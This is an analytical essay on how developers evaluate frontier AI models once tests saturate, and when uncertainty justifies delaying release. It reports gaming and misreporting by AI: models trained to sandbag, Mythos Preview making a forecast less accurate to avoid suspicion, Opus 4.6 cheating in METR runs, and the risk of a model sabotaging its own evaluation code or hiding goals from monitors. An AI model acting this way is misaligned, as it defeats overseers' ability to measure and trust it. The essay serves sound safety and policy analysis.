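In the first phase, the investigators spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would average two and a half.

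The training did help in another way, because every sandbagging model showed its full ability on a task after a single correct demonstration of it. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer that only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why it did badly before. Demonstrations of other tasks did not work, and neither did training the models to stop refusing. The failure of refusal training matters because developers commonly test versions of a model without refusals and might assume that these show everything it can do.

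The game does not show how common sandbagging is or how often evaluators would catch it. It involved one team of investigators and models built from a single, older base model. Models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that come to sandbag by accident, because they don't reason in writing about what they are doing. They may also be easier to fix with a demonstration than a model that sandbags to pursue a goal of its own.

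Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scan 1,000 transcripts of Mythos Preview's dangerous-capability evaluations for refusals, deliberate errors and similar behaviour. Researchers reviewed the 20 it flagged and found one possible case of sandbagging, the forecasting answer that Mythos Preview had made less accurate to avoid suspicion. This is mildly reassuring, but reading transcripts was among the methods that failed in the game. In a separate set of tests on covert behaviour, Anthropic also acknowledged a remaining risk of sandbagging, because it had not trained Mythos Preview on those tasks.

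### Models that help to build their own tests

Developers increasingly use AI to prepare and check their tests, and sometimes they use the model they are testing. Anthropic reported that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems. Ordinary mistakes in that work could raise or lower a score. A model trying to hide its abilities could also deliberately lower its scores on every test that used the code it had altered.

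Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. This reasoning is partly circular, since the evidence about a model's goals also comes from tests. The company warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, staff may accept code changes "they don't fully understand". But AI help also has benefits. The automated check that used a Claude model found grading failures in Opus 4.6's research tests. It also detected Opus 4.6 breaking the rules of a task, a problem that people had found by hand in the previous model.

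### Which errors more testing can shrink

More time and money can reduce many of these errors. Testers can raise token limits, try several scaffolds, repeat trials under equal conditions and inspect failures for bugs. But elicitation is never complete, because someone may build a better scaffold after the model's release. Bugs also cause a larger share of failures as models improve, even if the number of bugs stays the same. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects every answer to 5 questions out of 100. A model that can answer half of the other questions fails about 52 in all, about a tenth of them because of the grader. A model that can answer 95% of the others fails about ten, about half of them because of the grader. Fixing the five questions removes the error in both cases.

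Repeating a test doesn't correct for a model that underperforms every time, cheating that the testers can't see, or faults that a model has introduced into the testing software. It only produces a more precise estimate of the wrong score. All three problems are likely to get worse as models improve, because a more capable model can find more ways to cheat and is better at recognising tests, and staff will have more reason to let it write their code.

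Developers are also working to strengthen some of the abilities that make a model's true ability uncertain. Barrett and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, about Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument relies partly on the model's limited situational awareness (its understanding of what it is and what is happening around it). Situational awareness makes a model more useful to customers, but it also includes recognising a test. The reviewers recommend that such an argument specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

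Training on a correct demonstration, the most promising remedy for sandbagging, may also become harder. In the game, the demonstrations came from a stronger model. The developer of the strongest model must get them from people, which is difficult when the task is at the limit of what experts can do. How much a developer gains by waiting therefore depends on what it does in the meantime. A few more weeks of the usual tests could settle a question about token limits, but detecting hidden underperformance requires better methods, which Taylor and colleagues consider a longer-term research problem.

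## What do developers rely on when tests no longer rule danger out?

A developer whose automated tests are saturated still has to decide whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. For its 2026 models, Anthropic relied mostly on human judgment. Its staff judged how well the models did research, and outside biologists judged how much help the models gave. The company also looked at how fast its models were improving and built harder tests from real software. Anthropic concedes that its remaining methods involve "more fundamental uncertainty" than scored tests.

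### Asking the staff

In February 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether they thought it more likely than not that Opus 4.6, with better scaffolds and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had gone to the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one also included people from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

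Eleven of the 16 thought a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the five who gave the more worrying answers had also given answers inconsistent with them, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The company then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement.

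Anthropic describes following up only with the people who had answered yes, so the follow-up could only lower the number of yes answers. It probably corrected some misunderstandings, but some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examines a later document that cites the survey, adds that the follow-up may have put pressure on people to change their answers. METR could not tell how much this mattered without a fuller description of the process, and classed it as a minor issue. It objected more seriously to the survey itself, which it did not think would reliably catch dangerous abilities as they emerged. METR believed it was still feasible to build tests that put an upper bound on what current models could do, and recommended that Anthropic build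 them.

In a separate review, of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR criticised the answer options given to employees. The lowest was a probability under 50%, so an employee who thought a replacement almost impossible would have given the same answer as one who put the chance at 45%, a large difference for a threshold this serious. METR also thought the framing could bias the replies, and it called the evidence inadequate. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on evidence from outside the report.

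The staff's comments are more informative than the count. Several thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job, since with some human guidance it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day. But it missed simple solutions, struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large bodies of code. Anthropic also reviewed how its staff used the model and found a significant number of real research tasks that it had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is better evidence than a forecast because it concerns work the model attempted. However, Anthropic called the investigation preliminary and did not publish a failure rate.

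For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, although it suspected that doing so would lower the numbers. Before any follow-up, about as many people gave worrying answers for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was far better on nearly every test. Perhaps the improvement had little to do with what makes a good researcher, but it is at least as likely that a survey this small is too noisy to detect the change.

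By then the threshold was the ability to replace the whole research staff or to dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that can't replace a beginner can't replace everyone, so the survey is relevant to the first ability. It is less relevant to the second, because a model might speed up research through a few narrow skills without being able to do anyone's whole job. Anthropic considered this unlikely. It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving its models that narrow skills would have to be extraordinary to make a dramatic difference, and that staff would notice skills that strong.

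The verdict on Mythos Preview rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment, a less formal basis than a survey. The officer talked to employees, observed their work, and concluded that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to explain this conclusion. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some of them after asking it to check its facts. In another, it was supposed to make a program faster, but ran about 160 more experiments at the end, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement.

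You wouldn't expect a good researcher to make these mistakes, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate the model's limits, so they don't show how often it fails. Anthropic admits that outsiders will find the company's own judgement hard to check, because the model does very well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test.

### Biologists as judges

To assess biological weapons risk, Anthropic relies on expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get a model to help with the harm and then judge how useful it was. More than a dozen experts did this with Mythos Preview. They rated its help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide.

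Anthropic set a bar for the experts' ratings at each of its two thresholds. A median rating of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic training make a known weapon. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts would suggest that it could help a more capable team make a new and far more destructive one. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. These ratings are consistent with Anthropic's decision to apply strong filters and its conclusion that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

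The ratings could be wrong in either direction. They may be too high, because several experts found that the model helped most in the fields they knew least, and one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. They may also understate the danger, because an attacker might need only one crucial insight, and with a bar of one third, Anthropic would not count a single top rating as a sign of the higher capability. The experts agreed more on the model's weaknesses. It tended to propose complicated plans over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated on bad ideas instead of challenging them.

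Uplift trials depend less on impressions, because graders compare what people produce with and without the model. In the virology protocol trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who had used Opus 4.6. Both groups had three days, so this comparison is fairer than the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was fewer than 1.8 errors.

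Anthropic had recently tightened that bar. In earlier rounds, it had treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important signal of growing ability, but by the time it reported on Opus 4.6, it had lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all missed both thresholds, but Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old one.

There is good reason to use the stricter figure, because a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work. But a team with time and some skill could find and fix errors along the way, and then the number remaining would matter a great deal. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on a threshold that nobody knows how to set. It might also be better to look at the best result than the average, since the danger may come from one person who succeeds. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical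 errors, the same as the best with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, and these averaged 4.0 errors. The model did about as well as trained biologists working with it, though the samples are too small for a firm comparison.

Two other trials tested whether people could come up with something new with a model's help. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists into a group with the model and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours to design novel biological workflows. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. For Mythos Preview, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. No plan was both much improved by the model and likely to work, and the graders saw no clear advance on earlier models.

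With only ten people, this is weak evidence that success is rare. If one in five such biologists could produce a workable plan with the model's help, a group of ten would still have no successes about 11% of the time. Larger trials would reduce the uncertainty, but they take longer and need many qualified people. The trials are already so slow that Anthropic runs them on an earlier version of each model and relies on automated tests to check that the released version has similar abilities.

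All these trials end with a written plan, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, novices did the laboratory work themselves. Those with AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole sequence of tasks than those with only the internet. This supports the view that hands-on skill is a barrier. But the models dated from mid-2025, so the trial does not show how much a novice would gain from Mythos Preview.

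### Measuring the pace of progress

The danger of using AI for AI research is that progress accelerates, so a developer can look for the acceleration directly. If models are improving at a steady rate, AI is probably not speeding up the work much, and the developer can rule out the danger. If they are improving faster, the developer needs to investigate, because AI may or may not be the reason.

To measure the trend, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. It plotted the scores of its best models over time, fitted one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divided the later slope by the earlier slope. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year and then by 25, this slope ratio would be 2.5. Anthropic tried three dates for the break between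 the two periods, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

By this measure, the company's pace of progress had at least roughly doubled, and the trend did not rule out the danger. The figures are very uncertain because only a few models define each line, few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and another reasonable choice of benchmarks would have changed its score. Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. The upward bend remained, though its size varied considerably.

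A doubling would cross the capability threshold only if automated research had caused it. Anthropic's verdict therefore depended on how it explained the bend, and the company gave four reasons for thinking AI was not responsible.

The most direct argument was that human researchers had made the advances behind the improvement. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had received no significant help from the models available at the time. This would settle the matter if the public could check it, but Anthropic called the details research-sensitive and did not publish them. It gave some of them to outside reviewers.

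It also pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the bend in the index cannot show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. This is true, but it also makes the index less reassuring, because even a straight line would not have shown that the new model was unable to speed up development of the next one.

The third reason is that faster work does not speed up progress by the same amount. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers also need computing power to try their ideas at scale, and additional research effort brings diminishing returns. Anthropic calculated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw.

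If progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, and a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles progress, that power is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by about 30%, well short of doubling it. But this result is sensitive to the power. At 0.5, a fourfold gain would double progress. Anthropic did not publish the estimates behind its calculation, and people's reports of their own productivity are unreliable.

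Anthropic also checked early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first appeared, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims, which biases the result. The survey on Opus 4.6 had the same weakness.

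Together these reasons make it plausible that Mythos Preview was below the threshold in April 2026, though Anthropic was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. The margin may not have lasted long, since by November METR's redacted study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

### Harder tests from real software

Evaluators can still build informative tests of hacking because computers can check quickly and safely whether an attack works. Anthropic worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to find and fix flaws in one version of it. Opus 4.6 was good at finding the flaws but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla fixed the flaws, Anthropic turned the task into an evaluation that gave each model 250 attempts, starting from 50 groups of crashes.

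Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably at a task that the previous model had failed on almost every attempt. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections for the test, so a success did not amount to a complete attack on an ordinary user.

As with Cybench, the number of attempts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because almost all the successful ones relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did best. Across the tests it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The weaker Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on this harder test than on the original. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had correctly picked the two removed flaws as the most promising targets, but failed to exploit them and left the others largely unexplored.

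A developer can also let a model search for unknown flaws in current software. This test has no maximum score and is much closer to what real attackers do. It can show convincingly that a model is dangerous, as it did for Mythos Preview. It is much less useful for ruling out danger, because a model that finds nothing may have had too little time, or there may have been nothing to find.

Simulated networks fall in between. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours to carry out. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows what the model could do to a small, poorly protected company, but not whether it could succeed against a well-defended one.

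### Releasing Opus 4.6 without a clear rule-out

Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6 in February, before it had the slope ratio, even though most of its automated tests for AI research could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Its conclusion rested primarily on the 16-person survey. Anthropic described the argument as more tenuous than for any previous model, placed Opus 4.6 in "a gray zone", and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold.

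As a precaution, Anthropic applied its safety framework's requirements for models above that threshold to Opus 4.6, without finding that the model had crossed it. The framework required AI Safety Level 3 security, which the model already had, and a written case identifying the main risks from a model that pursues goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. This made the release less risky than it may appear, because the required protections would still be in place if the staff were wrong about the model's abilities, provided the written case was sound. But Anthropic published the case on 10 February, after the launch, and METR began its official review the next day, so neither the public nor METR could examine the finished argument before the release.

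Anthropic had no such backstop for biological weapons, and it admitted that its conclusion about the higher threshold for them was less clear than it would have liked. It had a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack and which abilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Even so, it applied only the safeguards for the lower threshold. A misjudgement would therefore have mattered more in biology than in AI research.

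Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Zvi Mowshowitz and others criticised such releases for resting on impressions. The criticism is hard to dispute as a description of the survey. Anthropic's answer is the written case, which it had promised with Opus 4.5 so that it would not have to depend on difficult and subjective judgements of ability.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* considers whether Opus 4.6 might contribute on its own initiative to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. It does not cover deliberate misuse by people. The report argues that Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, and that extensive testing found no sign of any. It also argues that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests, and that it is not good enough at secret reasoning and long,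 complex plans to do serious damage without being caught. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

This argument is broader than the inability argument because it adds evidence about what the model is inclined to do and about the company's monitoring. But its last two parts still depend on what the model cannot do, and for long software tasks Anthropic repeats the system card passage that relies on the survey of 16 employees. The monitoring also has gaps. Automatic checks of the company's internal coding tool covered a sample of at least 10% of prompts from most users, and Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end.

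METR agreed that the risk was very low but found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning. It was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals, partly because the model might recognise the tests. The model had also cheated in 19 of METR's runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR had not checked the two models in quite the same way. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In one of the significant objections, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly, ideally in testable form, which abilities sabotage would require.

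Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, which limits the review's independence, but METR did publish its disagreements. METR also disclosed that its confidence in its conclusion depended partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer cannot have when it decides whether to release a model.

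## When is not knowing a good reason to hold a model back?

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, nobody had shown that the model was above the thresholds for AI research or state weapons programmes, and nobody had clearly ruled it out. Test results alone do not settle whether a developer in this position should hold its model back. The argument for doing so runs:

1. The developer's tests cannot show that the model is below a capability threshold.
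2. The less the developer knows about the model's ability, the greater the chance that a model that seems to be below the threshold is really above it.
3. If the model is above the threshold, releasing it could do far more harm than releasing a safe model does good, and nobody could undo the harm.
4. Holding the model back costs less than the harm this would prevent on average.
5. Therefore the developer should hold the model back, at least for now.

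Saturation establishes only the first of these claims. The others depend on how close the model is to the threshold, how bad the harm would be, and what the developer gains by waiting.

### How wider uncertainty changes the odds

Suppose evaluators measure ability on a scale like that of item response theory, and their best estimate puts a model 2 units below the threshold. The standard deviation describes the typical size of the error in that estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, the chance that the model is above the threshold is 0.6%. If the standard deviation doubles to 1.6 and the best estimate stays the same, the chance rises to 10.6%, which is 17 times as high.

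Doubling the uncertainty raises the chance that the model is dangerous only because the estimate is below the threshold. If the estimate were 2 units above, the same doubling would lower that chance from 99.4% to 89.4%. The distance from the threshold also matters. A model estimated to be 6 units below it would have less than a 0.01% chance of being above it, even with the wider uncertainty. Uncertainty about what a program can do is therefore not always a good reason to hold it back.

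When a model saturates a test, its high score usually raises the best estimate of its ability. A perfect score also sets no upper limit on that ability, so much of the added uncertainty is on the dangerous side. Both effects increase the chance that the model is above the threshold.

### A toy decision

Whether 10.6% is too high depends on what is at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the model is worth 10 if it is safe and −200 if it is not. The developer could instead delay the release at a cost of 3. Assume for now that the delay settles the question, so that the developer ends up releasing a safe model and withholding a dangerous one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the average values are:

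- release now: 10(1 − p) − 200p
- wait, then decide: 10(1 − p) − 3

The developer could also release the model with restrictions, which is worth 4 if the model is safe and −20 if it is not, or never release it, which is worth 0.

| Choice | Narrow uncertainty (0.6% chance of danger) | Wide uncertainty (10.6% chance of danger) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8.7 | −12.2 |
| Wait, then decide | 6.9 | 5.9 |
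| Restricted release | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

The developer should release the model when uncertainty is narrow and wait when it is wide. The decision switches when the probability of danger, p, reaches 1.5%, where the expected harm, 200p, equals the loss from delay. If the best estimate stays 2 units below the threshold, a standard deviation of about 0.92 is enough to reach that probability, so a modest increase in uncertainty can change the decision.

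The benefit of a safe release appears in both formulas and cancels out. To argue against a short delay, a developer therefore has to show that the delay itself would do harm, for example because people would die while waiting for a treatment, and not only that it expects the model to do enormous good.

If the developer would learn nothing during the delay, waiting has only downsides. At a 10.6% chance of danger, the best remaining choice is a restricted release, which is worth about 1.5 on average. With these numbers, it stays the best choice for any chance of danger between about 3% and 17%. General release is better below that range, and not releasing the model is better above it.

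Most delays would teach the developer something without settling whether the model is dangerous. Suppose a delay produces a test that catches some dangerous models and never flags a safe one. For a model with a 10.6% chance of being dangerous, waiting for this test is better than an immediate restricted release only if the test catches at least about four in five dangerous models.

These calculations treat a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a certain loss equal to its average, but most people do not. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) gives the example of a choice between losing $20 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble loses an average of $19.80, slightly less than $20, but most people prefer the certain loss, which is also why they buy insurance. A developer with the same preference would start to hold models back at less than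 a 1.5% chance of danger.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the reasoning behind such delays in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Because development can't be undone, preserving the land for now lets someone decide after learning more. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which the OECD calls quasi-option value and defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who published on it in the same year. Quasi-option value exists only if there is uncertainty, the action is irreversible, and the decision-maker can learn by waiting. It doesn't depend on the decision-maker being averse to risk.

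Showing that more testing would be informative is not enough to justify a pause, because the loss from delay can exceed the value of what is learned. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning for someone who waits from the net value of waiting. In the toy decision with narrow uncertainty, learning is worth about 1.2 because it removes a 0.6% chance of losing 200. The delay causes a loss of 3, so waiting would leave the developer about 1.8 worse off.

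Releasing a model is also less final than building on a wilderness if the developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it. Withdrawal does not undo an attack that has already happened, but it may prevent the next one. If withdrawal cut the loss in the toy decision from 200 to 40, the developer should wait only if the chance of danger were above 7.5%. A developer that publishes the model's files cannot limit the loss this way.

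Waiting can also prevent some kinds of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which delays a technology's benefits, from learning by doing, which risks irreversibly spreading a dangerous technology. METR relied partly on learning by doing in its review of Opus 4.6, since weeks of public use without a major incident increased its confidence. In the paper's mathematical model, a regulator gets the best worst-case result by limiting how fast a company can scale up a technology and adjusting the limit as information arrives. A permanent ban or a fixed date for full release would ignore that information.

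A restricted release lets a developer learn from real use on a smaller scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)*, which models how companies adopt AI, compares full deployment, waiting and a limited pilot. The pilot costs money, but the company learns from it and can still abandon the project. It is worth paying for only if it helps the company make a better decision later. Likewise, a developer learns little from a restricted release if it doesn't study how the selected users use the model. The comparison is imperfect because a company running a pilot mostly risks its own money, whereas a misused AI model can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

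### Weak and strong precaution

In environmental law, acting before the evidence is complete is usually called the precautionary principle. Sunstein describes a range of versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

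Sunstein also reports four versions distinguished by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Applied to AI models, they would amount to these rules:

- Uncertainty about a danger does not rule out restrictions.
- Restrictions should include a margin of safety, so that they begin below the level of ability at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- A developer must use the best available safeguards unless it can show that the model poses no appreciable risk.
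- A developer must not release the model at all unless it can show that the model poses no appreciable risk.

Precautionary treatment is closest to the rule about safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that several companies took this approach in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

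The toy decision supports the weak principle, because waiting can be the better choice even when the chance of danger is well under one in ten. It does not support a ban on every model that might be dangerous, since release is the better choice at 0.6%. Sunstein considers the weak versions sensible and thinks the main task is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence controls. If an AI model saturates a proxy test, that might justify better tests and a published account of the uncertainty. If expert ratings or uplift trials also pointed towards danger, that would justify restricting the release.

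### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It hardly mattered who bore that burden while developers could point to low scores. Once the tests are saturated, neither a developer nor its critics can prove whether a model is above the threshold, so the developer must hold the model back if the burden is its own and may release it if the burden is on its critics.

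One reason to place the burden on the developer is that it has the model, the test results and the staff to investigate further. Sunstein cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who makes this point about proponents of risky activities in general but warns that it can lead to excessive regulation. Another reason is that developers earn much of the benefit of a release while other people suffer most of the harm. If the developer in the toy decision counted only a tenth of the harm, it would treat an unsafe release as a loss of 20. At a 10.6% chance of danger, it would then value a general release at 6.8 and waiting at 5.9, so it would choose to release the model even though the public would lose heavily on average.

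Drug regulation shows the downside of this arrangement. Regulators generally make a manufacturer test a new drug extensively before selling it. This protects patients from badly tested drugs, but Sunstein points out that it also produces a "drug lag", in which patients go without drugs that would have helped them.

Two differences complicate the comparison with AI. A drug company can meet its burden of proof by giving the drug to volunteers and measuring its effects. An AI developer has only proxies, and once its models pass those, it has no agreed way to meet the burden, which is a reason to demand less than proof. The second difference is a reason to demand more of the developer, because a patient who takes a new drug usually gets the benefit as well as the risk, while the victims of a misused model may never have heard of it.

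If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't put an upper bound on a model's ability, requiring developers to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability would amount to a permanent ban. A developer could more realistically prove that the risk is low enough, by showing that its safeguards would hold even if the model were above the threshold. In the toy decision, the risk would have to be below the level at which delay is worthwhile, which is low but not zero.

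### Precaution against what?

Sunstein rejects strong precaution because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them, including doing nothing. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which has its own dangers. Withholding an AI model can also cause harm. A model that finds flaws in software could help defenders fix them before an attack, and people who can't get one model may turn to a rival's model with weaker safeguards.

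The objection is sound against a rule based only on whether a risk exists, but much weaker against an argument that compares the sizes of the risks. Suppose a delay in the toy decision carries a 5% chance of a loss of 100 because attackers exploit flaws that the model would have helped to fix. The total expected loss from the delay rises from 3 to 8, so the developer should wait only if the chance of danger is above 4%. At 10.6%, waiting is still far better than a general release, but its value falls to 0.9. A restricted release that gave the defenders access would still be worth about 1.5, so it would be the better choice.

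Sunstein (2005) recommends weighing costs and benefits in this way in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*. He thinks strong precaution seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they focus on how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how likely it is. Both habits could distort a decision about an AI model. The victims of an attack carried out with the model's help would be identifiable, while the people who would have benefited from an earlier release would not.

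The forgone benefits can be large. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates them for a company that must devote all its computing power to safety research before continuing development. If the research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, the company's customers lose 13% of the value of its services over five years, including everything in the first two. If the research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the smallest loss under such a plan is 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research therefore reduces the loss from caution. The percentages depend on rough assumptions, many of them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not weigh the lost services against the reduced risk.

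### Waiting for evidence that may not come

Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem facing governments an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

A developer deciding on a single release faces a milder form of the dilemma because it can lift a restriction within days if better evidence arrives, while a legislature may need years to repeal a bad law. Acting early is therefore less risky for the developer, provided it really would lift the restriction.

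That may never happen, because uncertainty can persist or grow. The next model may saturate the replacement tests before the developer has finished with the current one, and a developer that insists on certainty could keep extending its pause. Each extension is worthwhile only if it has a good enough chance of answering the question. Suppose every round of waiting in the toy decision carries a loss of 3 and has a fixed chance of settling whether the model is dangerous. At a 10.6% chance of danger, waiting is better than a restricted release only if that fixed chance is at least 40%. Even a developer whose initial hopes were reasonable should lower its estimate of that chance after several rounds that settle nothing and, at some point, stop waiting. It should then choose between a restricted release and none, since failing to learn whether the model is safe is no reason for a general release.

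Gan finds a similar limit for a much larger pause. In this scenario, a regulator promises to cap the monthly chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, and to delay progress by no more than a year so that a rival can't catch up. To meet the cap, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. At the assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company uses all its computing power for it. The limit on delay leaves 30 months for safety research and development together. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, it alone takes more than 34 months, and the regulator can't keep both promises.

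Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator can't use the scenario to decide how long to pause. The scenario does show why the length of a pause is a poor guide to its value. Gan also separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of running existing models. A pause in development stops only the first.

### Made-up probabilities

All the numbers in the toy decision are invented, and a real developer would have to guess many of its own. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. Adding numbers could make the frameworks look more rigorous than they are. A developer could also start with the decision it wanted and pick a probability to match.

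A rough probability can still be useful, because the developer only needs to know whether it is above or below the switching point of 1.5%. For example, the bell curve may understate how often large errors occur. If the developer instead uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which allows more large errors, and keeps the standard deviations the same, one chance of danger rises from 0.6% to 1.1% and the other falls from 10.6% to 6.0%. Both stay on the same side of the switching point, so neither decision changes.

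The estimate of harm matters more. If the harm from an unsafe release were 20 instead of 200, a general release would be better than waiting at any chance of danger below 15%. Two people who agree about what the tests have shown could therefore disagree about the release because one expects a contained incident and the other expects a pandemic. When reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the switching point, people can't use the calculation to make the decision, but they can use it to identify what they disagree about.

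A developer that doesn't use numbers still has to guess. Anthropic concluded that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", which implies that the risk was below some acceptable level, but outsiders can't tell what that level was. A developer that stated its estimates of harm and its acceptable level of risk before testing would find it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

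Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose another check. Decision-makers would have to show that they understand the system and the case for its safety, for example by explaining both, making predictions and challenging the argument. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios but did not test whether it could measure a real decision-maker's understanding. They say nobody can justify deploying a model, or not deploying it, without sufficient understanding. By this standard, a developer that holds a model back also has to explain what it doesn't know and why that matters.

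### When the argument holds

Uncertainty about a model's ability is a good reason to hold it back only if that ability could plausibly lead to severe harm, and the estimate of it is close enough to the threshold that the true level could be on either side. The harm must also be large compared with the downsides of holding the model back, including any danger that doing so creates. The case is stronger when a release, or the damage it does, can't be reversed.

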